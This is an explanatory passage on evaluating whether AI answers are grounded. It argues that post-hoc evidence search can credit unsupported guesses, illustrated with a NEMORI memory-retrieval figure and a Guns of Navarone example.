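Li and colleagues' judge searched the original conversation, but the systems had answered from retrieved memories. NEMORI's retrieved memories covered all the annotated evidence for only 68.8% of the questions. For the rest, the judge could find support in parts of the conversation that NEMORI had not retrieved, and so count a lucky guess as supported.

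Searching for evidence after a system has answered can show whether a claim can be supported, which is what a reader needs to know when deciding whether to believe it. The search may not show whether the system had grounds for the claim, because that depends on what was available to the system at the time. For example, a web page published last week may prove a claim that the system made last month, but the system can't have used it. To check whether the system had grounds, an evaluator needs a saved copy of the context and, for answers from memory, some access to the training data.

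If the system that named *The Guns of Navarone* had only the footnote in its context, a later web search could raise the score from 1/2 to 2/2 by finding the excerpt about the Dodecanese Campaign. The excerpt would prove the claim about the film's inspiration, but the system's context would still not support that claim.
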